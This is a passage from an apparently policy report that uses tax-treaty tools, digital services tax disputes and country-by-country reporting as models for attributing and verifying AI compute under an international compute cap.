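Under exemption, the company pays H's rate, even if that is zero. Under credit, it pays whichever rate is higher.

A state that exempts foreign income may still count it when setting the tax rate on the taxpayer's other income. This matters mainly for individuals, whose rates rise with income, but it shows that a state can leave an item out of one calculation and use it in another.

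### When one state raises a transfer price

Neither method helps when the states have taxed two different companies. Suppose L now taxes profit at 10%, and the group charges the higher rent of $1 billion, so the provider earns $100 million and the leasing company $200 million. Examiners in P decide that the right rent is $900 million and raise the provider's taxable profit to $200 million. The two states now tax $400 million of profit, although the group earned only $300 million.

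Article 9(2) of the Model deals with this through a corresponding adjustment. L lowers the leasing company's profit by $100 million and gives up $10 million of tax. But L has to do this only if it agrees with P's figure. If L's own examiners think the right rent is $960 million, L will lower the profit by $40 million, and both states will still tax the other $60 million. Some treaties lack the paragraph, and the OECD's *Make Dispute Resolution Mechanisms More Effective*, a discussion draft for the BEPS project, listed its absence among the obstacles to settling disputes.

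### A company resident in two states

A company incorporated in one state and managed from another can be resident in both, so the treaty has to assign its residence to one of them. Older versions of the Model assigned it to the state of effective management, which a company could influence by moving its board meetings.

The OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017) replaced this test with a negotiation. The two states' tax authorities try to agree on one state of residence, considering where the company is managed, where it is incorporated and any other relevant factors. Until they agree, the company gets no treaty relief except what they both allow. The authorities can therefore delay while the company goes without relief, but the rule also gives companies a strong reason not to become resident in two states.

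### The mutual agreement procedure, step by step

When the automatic remedies fail, a company can ask for a mutual agreement procedure under Article 25. The 2017 text, reprinted in Dalhousie Libraries' *Article 25*, allows the company to take its case to the tax authority of either state within three years of first being notified of the action that led to the wrong tax. The company can do this even if it is also suing at home.

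The authority first decides whether the objection seems justified and whether it can fix the problem alone, for example by withdrawing its own adjustment. If it can't, it contacts the other state's authority. The two exchange position papers and negotiate, usually without the company present. They must carry out any agreement they reach, even if domestic deadlines for refunds have passed.

The two states may also fail to agree. The treaty requires only that they "endeavour" to settle the case. The OECD's Commentary, in a copy hosted by the publisher Linde Verlag, treats this as a duty to negotiate in good faith. A United Nations (2020) subcommittee wanted the UN's own commentary to make clear that states are not obliged to reach agreement.

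The company does not have to accept the result. Under the Commentary, it may wait for a court's judgment before deciding, though India disagrees, according to OECD records.

Action 14 of the BEPS project set a minimum standard for this procedure. Members must allow access to it in transfer pricing cases, publish guidance on how to apply, report statistics and aim to close cases within 24 months on average. The standard does not require them to accept arbitration.

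### Arbitration, and picking one side's figure

In July 2008 the OECD added an arbitration clause to its Model. *Arbitration under the OECD Model Convention*, in *Intertax*, explains that arbitration is mandatory if two years of negotiation fail and the taxpayer asks for it. The panel decides only the issues that are still open. The UN Model offers two versions of Article 25, one of which includes arbitration. Under that version, negotiators have three years to agree, and the tax authorities, not the taxpayer, can demand arbitration.

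Many treaties use final-offer arbitration, often called baseball arbitration because American baseball settles salary disputes this way. Each authority submits one figure, and the panel must choose one without giving reasons. Suppose P proposes a rent of $900 million, L proposes $960 million and the panel privately thinks $925 million is right. P wins because its figure is closer. L would have won with $940 million, so both sides have a reason to be moderate and may well settle before the panel meets. The method is less suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a permanent establishment exists, because there may be no moderate answer.

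In 2015, 20 countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, committed to mandatory arbitration. A 2017 multilateral treaty that amends many bilateral ones has an optional part on arbitration, which about 30 signatories adopted. China and India signed the treaty without that part. The United States did not sign, but several of its bilateral treaties have arbitration clauses. Under an EU directive, a company can ask a national court to appoint arbitrators if the governments don't. KPMG Meijburg & Co's *Insights from the Dutch MAP Annual Report 2025* describes a proposal to simplify the directive's complaint procedure.

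The commentary on the United Nations Model lists the arguments against arbitration. Opponents consider it a loss of sovereignty over tax and think it is too expensive for poorer countries. They also doubt that there are enough experienced, neutral arbitrators, and expect countries with little experience of arbitration to lose to those with more. The final-offer method makes arbitration cheaper, but it probably doesn't address the objection about sovereignty.

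### Caseload, duration and outcomes

The OECD's *Mutual Agreement Procedure Statistics* for 2025 separate transfer pricing cases, which here include disputes over the profit of a permanent establishment, from all others:

| 2025 | Transfer pricing | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 3,160 | 3,033 |
| Started | 1,236 | 1,656 |
| Closed | 1,187 | 1,784 |
| Open at the end | 3,209 | 2,905 |
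| Average duration (months) | 30.3 | 22.6 |

Both averages were lower than in 2024, but about a fifth of the open cases were more than four years old and nearly a tenth were more than six. Some countries are much slower than others. EY (2025) puts the US average for newer transfer pricing cases at 39.6 months in 2024, and Bloomberg Government's *OECD's Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step* names only Switzerland, Spain and Denmark as having closed such cases within the 24-month target that year.

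Most cases end in relief. The OECD (2025) reported that 76% of the cases closed in 2024 were fully resolved and only 4% ended without agreement. For transfer pricing cases, BDO's *Transfer Pricing News* reports that 75.7% ended with the double taxation fully removed and another 12.5% with partial or domestic relief. These figures exclude companies that paid twice and never applied for relief, perhaps because the sum was too small to justify years of professional fees.

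The statistics have double-counted some cases. BDO counts 1,265 transfer pricing cases started in 2024, while *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases* (Pinner, 2025) reports more than 2,500, probably because the higher figure includes each case once for each state. The OECD removes duplicates from newer cases by having both states use a common start date and reconcile their lists. It can't do this for older cases, because each state counted them by its own method and did not break them down by partner state.

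### Advance pricing agreements

A group can also try to settle the price before a dispute. In a bilateral advance pricing agreement, it proposes a method to both tax authorities, such as setting the rent so that the lessor earns 8% a year on the cost of the chips. If both accept the method, neither will challenge the rent for a fixed term, often five years, as long as the facts stay broadly as the group described them.

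This is also slow. According to the OECD's *Advance Pricing Arrangement Statistics*, authorities granted 943 agreements in 2025, after an average of 40.2 months. Some agreements are probably counted twice, because states don't have to reconcile these figures. The United States concluded 110 in 2025, down from 142 the year before, and took 44.1 months on average, according to EY (2026), which suspects that staff and budget cuts were partly to blame. If the example group applied on the day it installed its chips and waited 40 months, two thirds of the chips' five-year life would be over. But authorities can often apply the agreed method to earlier years too, which reduces the harm from the delay.

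### One cluster in two ledgers

Suppose that under a compute agreement H counts the example cluster by site and P counts it by operator. They also convert its 100,000 accelerators into H100s differently: H gets 200,000, while P, which uses another measure of speed, gets 250,000. The tax remedies would have the following effects:

| Remedy | H's ledger | P's ledger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 250,000 | 450,000 |
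| P exempts what H may count | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| P credits what H has counted | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Negotiation, before any agreement | 200,000 | 250,000 | 450,000 |
| Negotiation, if they settle on 225,000 in H | 225,000 | 0 | 225,000 |

Exemption is the simplest, but it makes P accept H's measure. Credit keeps the total at the higher of the two measures, so the group gains nothing if H undercounts. But P's ledger then contains 50,000 H100s that no inspector could find, because they are only the difference between two conversion rates. Agreeing on one conversion table in advance would remove this difference and be much easier than agreeing on an arm's length rent.

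P could also copy the rule on tax rates by leaving the cluster out of its national total but counting it when deciding whether the provider is large enough to need stricter supervision. This would prevent a provider from escaping P's supervision by building all its clusters abroad.

A corresponding adjustment would be useful for chip-hours. Suppose a provider has recorded 24 million chip-hours for a customer in state E, and inspectors in D find that a developer in D ran the job. D would add the 24 million to its total and E would subtract them, if E accepted the finding. Both ledgers would need to record the same job number and start date. Otherwise, the states would have the same trouble matching entries as the OECD had with its older cases.

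### A cluster that nobody counts

The opposite error, in which no state claims an item, is harder to correct because nobody involved has a reason to complain. A company that is taxed twice will ask for a mutual agreement procedure, but a company that pays no tax won't. Governments that wanted to stay under a compute cap wouldn't ask for one either, so a compute agreement would have to let other members, or an independent secretariat, open a case.

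Tax treaties began to address double non-taxation more directly in 2017, when the OECD added to the Model's preamble the aim of relieving double taxation without creating opportunities for non-taxation. The Model also limits when P must exempt profit. If P thinks the provider has a permanent establishment in H, but H reads the treaty as barring it from taxing the provider, P does not have to exempt the profit. P can therefore tax profit that would otherwise go untaxed because the two states interpret the treaty differently. If H agrees that it may tax the profit but chooses not to, P must still exempt it, although some treaties have a stricter clause under which P exempts only profit that H actually taxes.

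Another set of BEPS rules covers mismatches between national laws. If the provider's payment counts as deductible rent in P but as an exempt dividend in L, P should refuse the deduction. If P doesn't, L should tax the payment.

The ordinary exemption would be dangerous for compute, because H could have the right to count the cluster and rate it at zero. Under the credit method, P would then count all of it, much as P collects the top-up tax when L doesn't.

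### Slow procedures and short-lived chips

A dispute over which state counts a cluster would resemble the "other" tax cases more than a transfer pricing case, because nobody would have to estimate a price. But the other cases take only about eight months less, so simpler facts alone would probably not shorten a dispute to weeks. If a dispute began a year after the chips were installed and took the average 22.6 months, the chips would be almost three years old when it ended. If the company first used the full three years it has to apply, the chips would be past their five-year life.

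Delay also does more damage to a compute cap than to a tax. A tax authority that collected too much can repay it with interest, which leaves the company roughly where it should have been. Correcting a compute ledger three years late doesn't undo a training run. The parties to the agreement could deduct the excess from the state's next allowance, but that would help little if the cap was meant to prevent the run.

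What happens while the dispute is pending therefore matters more than it does in tax. One option, suggested by the rule on dual residence, is to give no relief until the states agree. H and P would both count the whole cluster, leaving each with less room for other clusters. But a state with plenty of unused allowance could hold out against one with none. A short deadline followed by final-offer arbitration would limit this for disputes about quantity, such as the conversion rate. It would work less well for deciding who the operator is, since each state's best offer might be that the other should count everything.

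Settling claims in advance looks more promising for compute than for transfer prices. A data centre takes months or years to build, and both governments could require a signed attribution before the operator installs any chips. The operator would then lose money every day the officials delayed. The governments would need to reopen the agreement only if the operator, the site or the customer changed.

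Some members would probably still refuse arbitration. If China, which has not accepted it for tax, also refused it for compute, its disputes with the United States could stay unresolved for as long as the chips lasted. The provisional count would then be the only one that applied, so negotiators should choose it as carefully as the permanent rule.

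## Digital services taxes and United States retaliation

Tax treaties oblige states to relieve double taxation only for the taxes they cover, which are mainly taxes on income. Several governments that did not want to wait for a global deal have therefore taxed the gross revenue that large digital companies earn from local users. Market states have used these digital services taxes to apply their own attribution rule without the consent of the United States, where most of the largest payers have their headquarters. The United States has been threatening retaliation since 2019.

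### How the tax works

A group owes the tax if its revenue passes two thresholds, one worldwide and one in the taxing state. It works out how much of its revenue from the listed activities comes from local users and pays a percentage of that amount, with no deduction for costs. The group owes the tax whether or not it has a permanent establishment in the state, and regardless of which of its companies signed the contracts.

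France taxes a platform's advertising revenue in proportion to the share of its advertisements shown to people in France. If a platform earns €2 billion a year from targeted advertising and shows 10% of its advertisements to people in France, its taxable revenue is €200 million and it owes €6 million at the French rate of 3%. The United Kingdom normally taxes all of a marketplace's revenue from a sale that involves a British user, but only half if the other user is in a country with a similar tax. This partly relieves double taxation without a treaty.

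| | France | United Kingdom | India (repealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% | 2% | 6% on online advertising, 2% on other online sales and services |
| In force | Since 2019 | Since 2020 | 6% levy 2016–2025, 2% levy 2020–2024 |
| Thresholds | €750 million worldwide, €25 million in France | £500 million worldwide, £25 million from UK users | 20 million rupees from India (2% levy) |
| Activities | Advertising, marketplaces, sale of user data | Search engines, social media, marketplaces | Almost anything a foreign company sold online |
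| Yearly yield | $875 million (2025) | £944 million (2025–26) | Roughly half a billion dollars at its peak |
| Cloud services | No | No | Yes, under the 2% levy |

The British figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), and the French revenue figure comes from Wham's *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, reports that the British, French, Italian, Spanish and Austrian taxes raised a total of $3.6 billion in 2025, 20% more than the year before.

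The provider in the example cluster would owe no digital services tax to Britain or France, because neither country's list of taxed services includes renting out computing capacity. If D had India's old 2% levy, it could collect $32 million a year from the developer's $1.6 billion payment.

### A 3% tax at two profit margins

Suppose D has a 3% tax that does cover cloud services. The provider owes $48 million a year, whatever its profit. If it pays its leasing affiliate $800 million in rent, it earns $300 million, a margin of 18.75%, and the tax takes 16% of its profit. If the rent is $1 billion, the provider earns $100 million, a margin of 6.25%, and the tax takes 48%.

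The group earns $300 million either way, so raising the rent does not reduce what it owes D. But an independent company whose true margin was 6.25% would also lose 48% of its profit, and one with a 3% margin would lose all of it. Britain softens this with an optional calculation for low-margin companies. It limits the tax to about 80% of the profit on the taxed activity, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing.

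The provider would get little relief at home. P would probably let it deduct the $48 million as a business expense, saving it $9.6 million at P's 20% rate. If the tax were an income tax covered by a treaty, P might have to credit the full $48 million.

### The case for the tax, and who bears it

*The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026) makes the main argument for the tax, which is that companies can shift turnover less easily than profit. Many of these companies pay more in digital services tax than in UK corporation tax. The tax is also cheap to run. Tax Justice UK, the campaign group that published the article, cites a government review that put the cost of implementing the tax at £6.3 million, against receipts of around £800 million in 2024–25.

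The American complaint is that governments chose thresholds and activities that pick out American companies and spare most of their local rivals, even though none of these taxes mentions nationality. Wham puts the cost to US companies of the five European taxes at over $13 billion between 2020 and 2025. TaxWatch, a British research group, disputes the claim that the UK tax overwhelmingly targets American companies. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that 32 companies paid it in 2025–26, up from 28, and that a growing share were not American.

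A count of companies is weak evidence, though, because the payments are unequal. In the first year, five groups paid about 90% of the British tax, so American companies probably still pay most of it. Whether this is discrimination depends on which companies are compared. A European marketplace of the same size pays the same rate, but many large European companies are in industries the tax doesn't cover.

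It is also unclear how much of the cost stays with the companies. Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in the UK, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* reports that the British review acknowledged "some evidence" of higher consumer prices. The review also took the continued growth of digital markets as a sign that the tax had done little harm, but a market can grow while advertisers and sellers pay the tax. To the extent that they do, both the American complaint and the claim that the tax makes technology giants pay their share are weaker.

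### Investigations and a truce, 2019 to 2021

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's chief trade negotiator, investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and retaliate against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) notes that "commerce" includes services and investment, so a foreign tax on online advertising can qualify.

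The USTR opened a case against France in July 2019. A year later it announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2020 it also opened cases against ten more jurisdictions, including India, the United Kingdom and the European Union (Crowell & Moring, *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*, 2020). In January 2021 it found the British tax unreasonable or discriminatory, according to CCIA (2026). That June the USTR announced tariffs on Britain, India and four other countries and immediately suspended them.

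In October 2021 the United States reached an agreement with Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria. The five countries could keep their digital services taxes until Pillar One took effect, and the United States would drop its tariffs. A company that had by then paid more in these taxes than it would have owed under Amount A over a similar period could subtract the difference from its later Amount A tax. For example, a company that had paid €100 million but would have owed €60 million under Amount A would get a credit of €40 million. India and Türkiye later made similar agreements with the United States.

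The truce, which depended on a treaty that never took effect, expired in mid-2024. The British digital services tax is now in its seventh year. Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) describes it as a stopgap, passed in 2020 while the government waited for an international agreement.

### The pressure of 2025

In January 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum rejecting the global tax deal. In a second memorandum in February, he told the United States Trade Representative to consider reopening the digital tax cases. The second memorandum concerned six countries (investingLive, 2026).

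India had already dropped its 2% levy in August 2024, before Trump returned to office. It ended the 6% levy on April 1, 2025, the day before he announced tariffs on most of the world. By late August 2025 the United States was still charging a 50% tariff on many Indian goods, half of it because India was buying Russian oil.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a proposed Section 899 of the tax code. It would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from any country with an "unfair foreign tax" by five percentage points a year, up to 20. The bill's definition of unfair taxes included both digital services taxes and the undertaxed profits rule of Pillar Two. Congress removed the section in late June, after the G7 understanding that led to the side-by-side package. With this threat, the United States won a concession on the undertaxed profits rule,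 but the understanding did not require any country to repeal a digital services tax.

Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax the same week. The tax applied retroactively from 2022, and the first payments were due on June 30. Trump broke off trade talks on June 27, and Prime Minister Mark Carney scrapped the tax two days later to restart them. Trump ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement. The UK kept its own tax, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025). That tax had also remained in place after the US–UK trade deal of May 2025.

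The USTR began to threaten companies as well as goods. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports a warning that American law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. The USTR named several European companies that benefit from access to the US market, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral.

### The tariff ruling and the threat of June 2026

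On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the administration had used to put tariffs on almost any country at short notice. The administration then turned to a 150-day tariff under another law while it prepared new Section 301 cases. White & Case's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations of 16 US trade partners* lists digital services taxes among the subjects the USTR planned to cover, and notes that Section 301 tariffs have no comparable limits on their rate or duration. According to Hubacker (2026), in *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April he had some actions on digital trade barriers in draft.

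The threats grew over the following months. Trump warned Britain of a "big tariff" in April and in June threatened France with a 100% tariff on its wine. Irish and de La Hamaide report in *Macron maintains France will not bend to Trump over digital tax* that President Macron refused to drop the tax. France had already shown some caution. According to FOX Business' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital services tax*, the National Assembly had voted in October 2025 to double the rate to 6%, but ministers blocked the increase.

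On June 26 Trump extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He said the 100% tariff would apply "immediately" and override any trade deal, Chiacu and Lawder report in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax*. His statement referred to European countries that were about to adopt such a tax, so it is unclear whether it also covered countries that already had one. After the Supreme Court's ruling, it was also doubtful that the tariff could apply immediately, because a Section 301 tariff requires an investigation first. The findings from the earlier cases might shorten the process for some countries.

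Greer told Britain's new government in August that the threats were "not a bluff", as quoted in The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). But the Section 301 cases that the United States has pursued this year are mostly not about digital taxes. The two investigations that opened in March concern excess supply and forced labour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The case against the EU that Trump announced in July concerned fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The findings that USTR (2026) published in November against 14 economies concern industrial overcapacity.

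### The EU's proposed levy

The European Union considered a tax of its own despite the threat. On November 21, 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, included a 3% levy in his proposal for the 2028–2034 budget. It would apply to companies with global revenue above €750 million and EU digital revenue above €50 million. It would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, but again not cloud services.

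The European Commission first proposed a similar tax in 2018, but the revenue would have gone to national treasuries rather than the EU budget, as now proposed. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that the new levy would raise €5.9 billion a year. It would come on top of the taxes that France, Italy and Spain already charge, so a marketplace with a 10% margin could pay 3% twice on its French revenue, or 60% of its profit there.

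EU leaders ended their November 26 summit after one day without agreeing on new sources of revenue, according to B.T.'s *Costa tror fortsat på budgetaftale efter dybt splittet EU-topmøde* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still saw "broad support" for the digital tax. The leaders will try again at their December summit. Even if they agree on a budget, the levy will need its own law, which Costa's plan would put back on the Council's agenda in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*. EU tax laws need unanimity, so one government that feared American tariffs could block the levy.

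### When the leading state rejects the rule

Canada and India dropped their digital taxes under American pressure, while Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria were still collecting theirs in 2025. Dependence on the American market explains part of the difference. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, while EU members can retaliate as a bloc. But this does not explain why Britain, which negotiates alone, kept its tax. Canada may also have found its tax easier to drop because it had not yet collected the first payments, whereas the British Treasury would have lost revenue it already relied on. These explanations are hard to separate because there are few cases and the same trade talks covered many other disputes.

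The pressure also affected governments that did not repeal their taxes. France kept its rate at 3%, and Italy reportedly considered repeal, although it had recently broadened its tax by removing the domestic revenue threshold. These governments have to weigh revenue from the tax against exports from unrelated industries. The French tax raises about $875 million a year, while French wine sales to the United States are worth more than $2 billion.

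If the United States rejected a rule for attributing compute, it could restrict exports of accelerators, a more direct form of retaliation than a tariff on wine. A country whose developers depend on American chips or cloud providers might give way faster than Canada did.

Other states would also have less power to apply the rule alone than they have to tax digital services. Britain can tax Google's revenue from British users without American help, because Google wants to keep doing business in Britain. D could not check its own developer's reports of rented compute without the provider's records in P. Other governments could publish an estimate of American compute, but that would not make the United States stay under a cap.

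If the United States refused to take part, other states could still count the data centres on their own territory, including those that American companies operate. On the rough figures cited earlier, the total would miss 54% of the world's large data-centre capacity, compared with 76% if the agreement counted by operator. Counting by site therefore loses less capacity when the leading state stays out.

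## Country-by-country reports as an inventory of multinational activity

A state can inspect the clusters on its own territory, but the records of who owns, runs and rents the machines may be abroad. Tax examiners had a similar problem with multinationals, because they could see the local subsidiary's accounts but often not those of the rest of the group. To address this, Action 13 of the BEPS project introduced the country-by-country report, which is probably the closest thing in tax to an inventory of a multinational's activity.

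### What a group reports

The rules cover groups that operate in more than one jurisdiction and had revenue of at least €750 million in the previous year. The ultimate parent files one report with its own tax authority within 12 months of the end of the financial year. Under the directive adopting the standard (European Union, 2016), that authority has another three months to send the report to every member state where the group has a resident company or a taxable permanent establishment.

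The report's first table has one line for each jurisdiction, showing revenue from outsiders and from other group companies, pre-tax profit, tax paid, tax accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets other than cash. A second table lists the group's companies in each jurisdiction and their main activities, and a third provides space for explanations.

Suppose the example group charges the higher rent of $1 billion. Valuing the chips at cost and ignoring offices in P, the most useful columns would be:

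| | Profit ($ million) | Employees | Tangible assets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 1,500 | 0 |
| H | 5 | 1,000 | 60 |
| L | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |

An examiner would notice L immediately, because it has two thirds of the profit and no employees. But the table doesn't show that L's assets are chips or that they are in H. D has no line. The developer's $1.6 billion payment appears as revenue in P, where the provider is resident. If the developer is large enough to file its own report, that report will also omit the rented cluster, because the template has no column for costs.

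### When the parent's state does not share the report

The model law in the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) includes a fallback called local filing. A state where the group has a resident subsidiary can demand the whole group's report from that subsidiary in three cases:

- The parent's state does not require the parent to file.
- The two states have a treaty that allows them to exchange tax information, but no working agreement to exchange these reports.
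- The parent's state has persistently failed to send the reports it holds, or has suspended exchange in breach of the agreement.

A group can avoid filing in many states by naming another of its companies as a "surrogate parent" to file in a state that exchanges reports.

The fallback has gaps. If P collects the report but has no tax treaty or information agreement with another state, none of the three cases applies, and that state can neither receive nor demand the report. The wording also covers only resident companies, so H apparently could not use it to demand a report from the provider's permanent establishment. A compute agreement should instead attach the reporting duty to the cluster, so that H could demand a report from whoever runs it.

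If a subsidiary doesn't have the group's figures, the EU directive requires it to ask the parent for them, file whatever it has, and tell the tax authority if the parent refuses. The authority must then inform the other member states and may impose penalties.

### Limits on use, and the yearly reviews

Tax authorities may use the reports to choose which groups to examine and to compile statistics. They may not adjust a transfer price based on a report alone. P could not tax L's $200 million just because L has no employees, but it could open an audit and correct the rent if the audit justified it.

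The reports are confidential. According to the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), an authority can suspend exchange with a partner that leaks or misuses them, after consulting that partner.

Governments review one another's compliance every year. The ninth review, the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), was published on October 19. It assessed 142 jurisdictions on their laws, their exchange of reports, and how they use the data and keep it confidential. The previous review found that more than 120 jurisdictions had reporting laws, up from 115, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025) described these laws as largely consistent with the standard and counted over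 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of jurisdictions. By late May 2026, 115 jurisdictions had signed the multilateral exchange agreement, RegFollower reports.

These reviews check whether governments have the right laws and procedures, not whether the companies' figures are accurate.

### Profits and assets in the wrong place

The original instructions excluded dividends between group companies from revenue but had no such rule for profit, so companies and governments differed on whether to include them there. Suppose the leasing company pays its $200 million profit to a holding company in another state, which passes it on to the parent in P. If both recipients include the dividend in their profit, the group reports $700 million although it earned $300 million.

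The OECD's 2024 guidance excludes these dividends from profit too, but only for financial years that begin on or after January 1, 2025, so older data will still have the fault. Most groups' first reports under the new rule are due by the end of December 2026, and many foreign authorities will not receive them until about March 2027.

The rules themselves create a second kind of double counting. Some partnerships are not resident for tax anywhere, so a group reports them on a separate line for "stateless" entities. If any of the partners belong to the same group, their shares are also reported under their own states. A group that held $1 billion of chips through such a partnership could therefore report $2 billion.

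The location of tangible assets is a bigger problem for compute. A group reports a company's assets under the state where the company is resident, except that a permanent establishment's assets go under the state where the establishment is situated. The leasing company probably has no permanent establishment in H, so the group reports its chips under L. FM magazine's *US, OECD issue country-by-country reporting guidance* notes that the same rule applies to staff. The global minimum tax rules, by contrast, take into account whether an asset is in its owner's territory.

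Other assets may not appear in any report. Under the guidance, accounting rules determine which companies belong to a group. If two groups each own half of a data-centre company and neither consolidates it in its accounts, neither reports its chips. An investment fund that values its companies as investments instead of consolidating them also leaves out their assets. This could matter for financing vehicles like the ones that lease chips to SpaceX, although SpaceX kept some of that hardware on its own balance sheet.

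### How large the double counting can be

The best-known measurement of double counting comes from a different dataset, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) survey of American multinationals. In *Double counting accounting*, Blouin and Robinson (2020) found that the profit holding companies reported a second time in this survey grew from 27% of foreign affiliates' net income in 1990 to 67% in 2016, and that a disproportionate share of it was in tax havens.

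They then recalculated the economist Kimberly Clausing's estimate that the US lost $77 billion to $111 billion in tax to profit shifting in 2012. Using her method but assigning profit to the affiliate that earned it, they got $10 billion.

They say Clausing accepted the criticism of the earlier work but kept using a BEA measure they consider unsuitable. The BEA added a warning to its website about the effect of complex corporate structures. A later study, *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies* (2026), explicitly addresses double counting in each of its data sources.

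The 67% figure is not an error rate for country-by-country reports. The Tax Justice Network's *SOTJ 2020 Methodology* (2020) argued that the reports probably avoid most double counting of profit, apart from dividends and stateless entities, but those exceptions can be large. For 2016, Blouin and Robinson found $39 billion of profit in Puerto Rico in the American country-by-country data and only $10 billion in data from tax returns, even though the tax returns cover more companies. They also report that the British government would not publish its country-by-country statistics until the inconsistent treatment of dividends had been addressed.

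### The EU's public version

The EU also requires large groups to publish some of this information. The European Commission proposed the rule so that the public could see whether companies pay tax where they make their profits. All member states have now put it into national law, according to KPMG (2026). For groups that use the calendar year, the first report covers 2025 and is due by the end of 2026, though Spain and some other countries set earlier deadlines.

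It is therefore too early to judge most of the results. A few reports are already public because Romania started early and required some groups to publish by the end of 2024 (KPMG, *Navigating the first wave of EU public country by country reporting*). In October, *Public CbCR* (Sotillos Jaime and Derqui, 2026) was still explaining how non-EU groups could file in Luxembourg.

The public report is less detailed than the confidential one. According to RegFollower, it covers each EU member state and the jurisdictions on the EU's list of non-cooperative jurisdictions. A group can combine its figures for all other countries. If H is in the EU but P and L are neither members nor on the list, readers will see $5 million of profit in H and $295 million in the rest of the world. The public report also leaves out tangible assets, so readers won't see the chips.

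If a non-EU parent refuses to supply the data, its EU subsidiaries must publish a statement saying so, according to Ecovis' *EU public Country-by-Country Reporting (CbCR)*. This rule would be easy to copy for compute. A provider's local company could state publicly that its parent had withheld the figures, even if no government could compel the parent to release them.

### A compute report for the example cluster

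A compute report would need one entry for each cluster. The tax template has only one line per group in each jurisdiction, so three data centres in H would produce a single figure. For the example cluster, with 100,000 accelerators, the entry might be:

| Reporting line | Entry | What the tax report already contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by model | 100,000 of one named model | Only the book value of all tangible assets together |
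| Site | Address of the data centre in H | No sites, and the chips' value appears under L |
| Title holder | Leasing company, resident in L | The company's name and residence, but not which assets it owns |
| Operator | Provider, resident in P | The company's name, residence and main activity, but not which machines it runs |
| Main renter | Developer, resident in D, with all 876 million chip-hours a year | Only total revenue from outside customers |

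The tax report identifies two of the three companies but none of the hardware. Book value is a poor substitute for a count of chips. If the group writes off its 100,000 chips evenly over five years, their book value falls to $1.6 billion after three years, even though the number of chips hasn't changed.

The filing threshold would also have to change. A company with all its data centres and subsidiaries in one country does not file a country-by-country report, however large it is, and neither does a young AI developer with little revenue. A compute agreement would have to base the duty to report on the size of the cluster, and apply it to governments and universities that run large clusters.

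The operator should file the main entry, because it knows what is installed and who uses it. The title holder and the renter would file shorter entries with the same cluster number, so that officials could match the three and count the chips once. If a joint venture or an investment fund owned the cluster, the operator would still have to report it.

The tax timetable would be much too slow. A 100-day training run that started on January 1, 2026, would finish in April 2026, but under the tax deadlines other governments might not receive the report until the end of March 2028. Quarterly reports would help, as would immediate notice when the operator or main renter changed.

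Publishing every line could reveal trade secrets and show attackers where the chips are. Members could publish totals by state and company, and share addresses and the renters' identities only with one another's inspectors.

### What a company's own figures can prove

Under a compute cap, a provider has little reason to report chips it doesn't have. If it reports 100,000 chips in H, there are probably at least that many, but there could be 120,000. If the agreement instead gave states a reason to claim more compute, the reported number would be closer to a maximum.

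Matching entries are reassuring only if the companies that filed them have different interests. The leasing company and the provider belong to one group, so they could easily agree on a false number. The developer is independent of them, but it may also want a low figure if D is close to its cap. The chip maker's sales records would be a better check. If it sold the leasing company 120,000 accelerators and the group reported 100,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 20,000. Inspectors would still need physical or technical checks to find the missing chips, and smuggled chips might not be in the sales records.

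The report also contains little information about what the chips did. The developer's entry of 876 million chip-hours could reflect one very large training run, hundreds of small ones, or a year of answering users' queries.

A compute agreement should therefore not copy the tax rule that bars adjustments based on the report alone. Under a cap, a state could safely add reported chips to its total immediately, since the company has admitted to having them, but the state should need an inspection before removing any.

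## Peer review and blacklists for uncooperative jurisdictions

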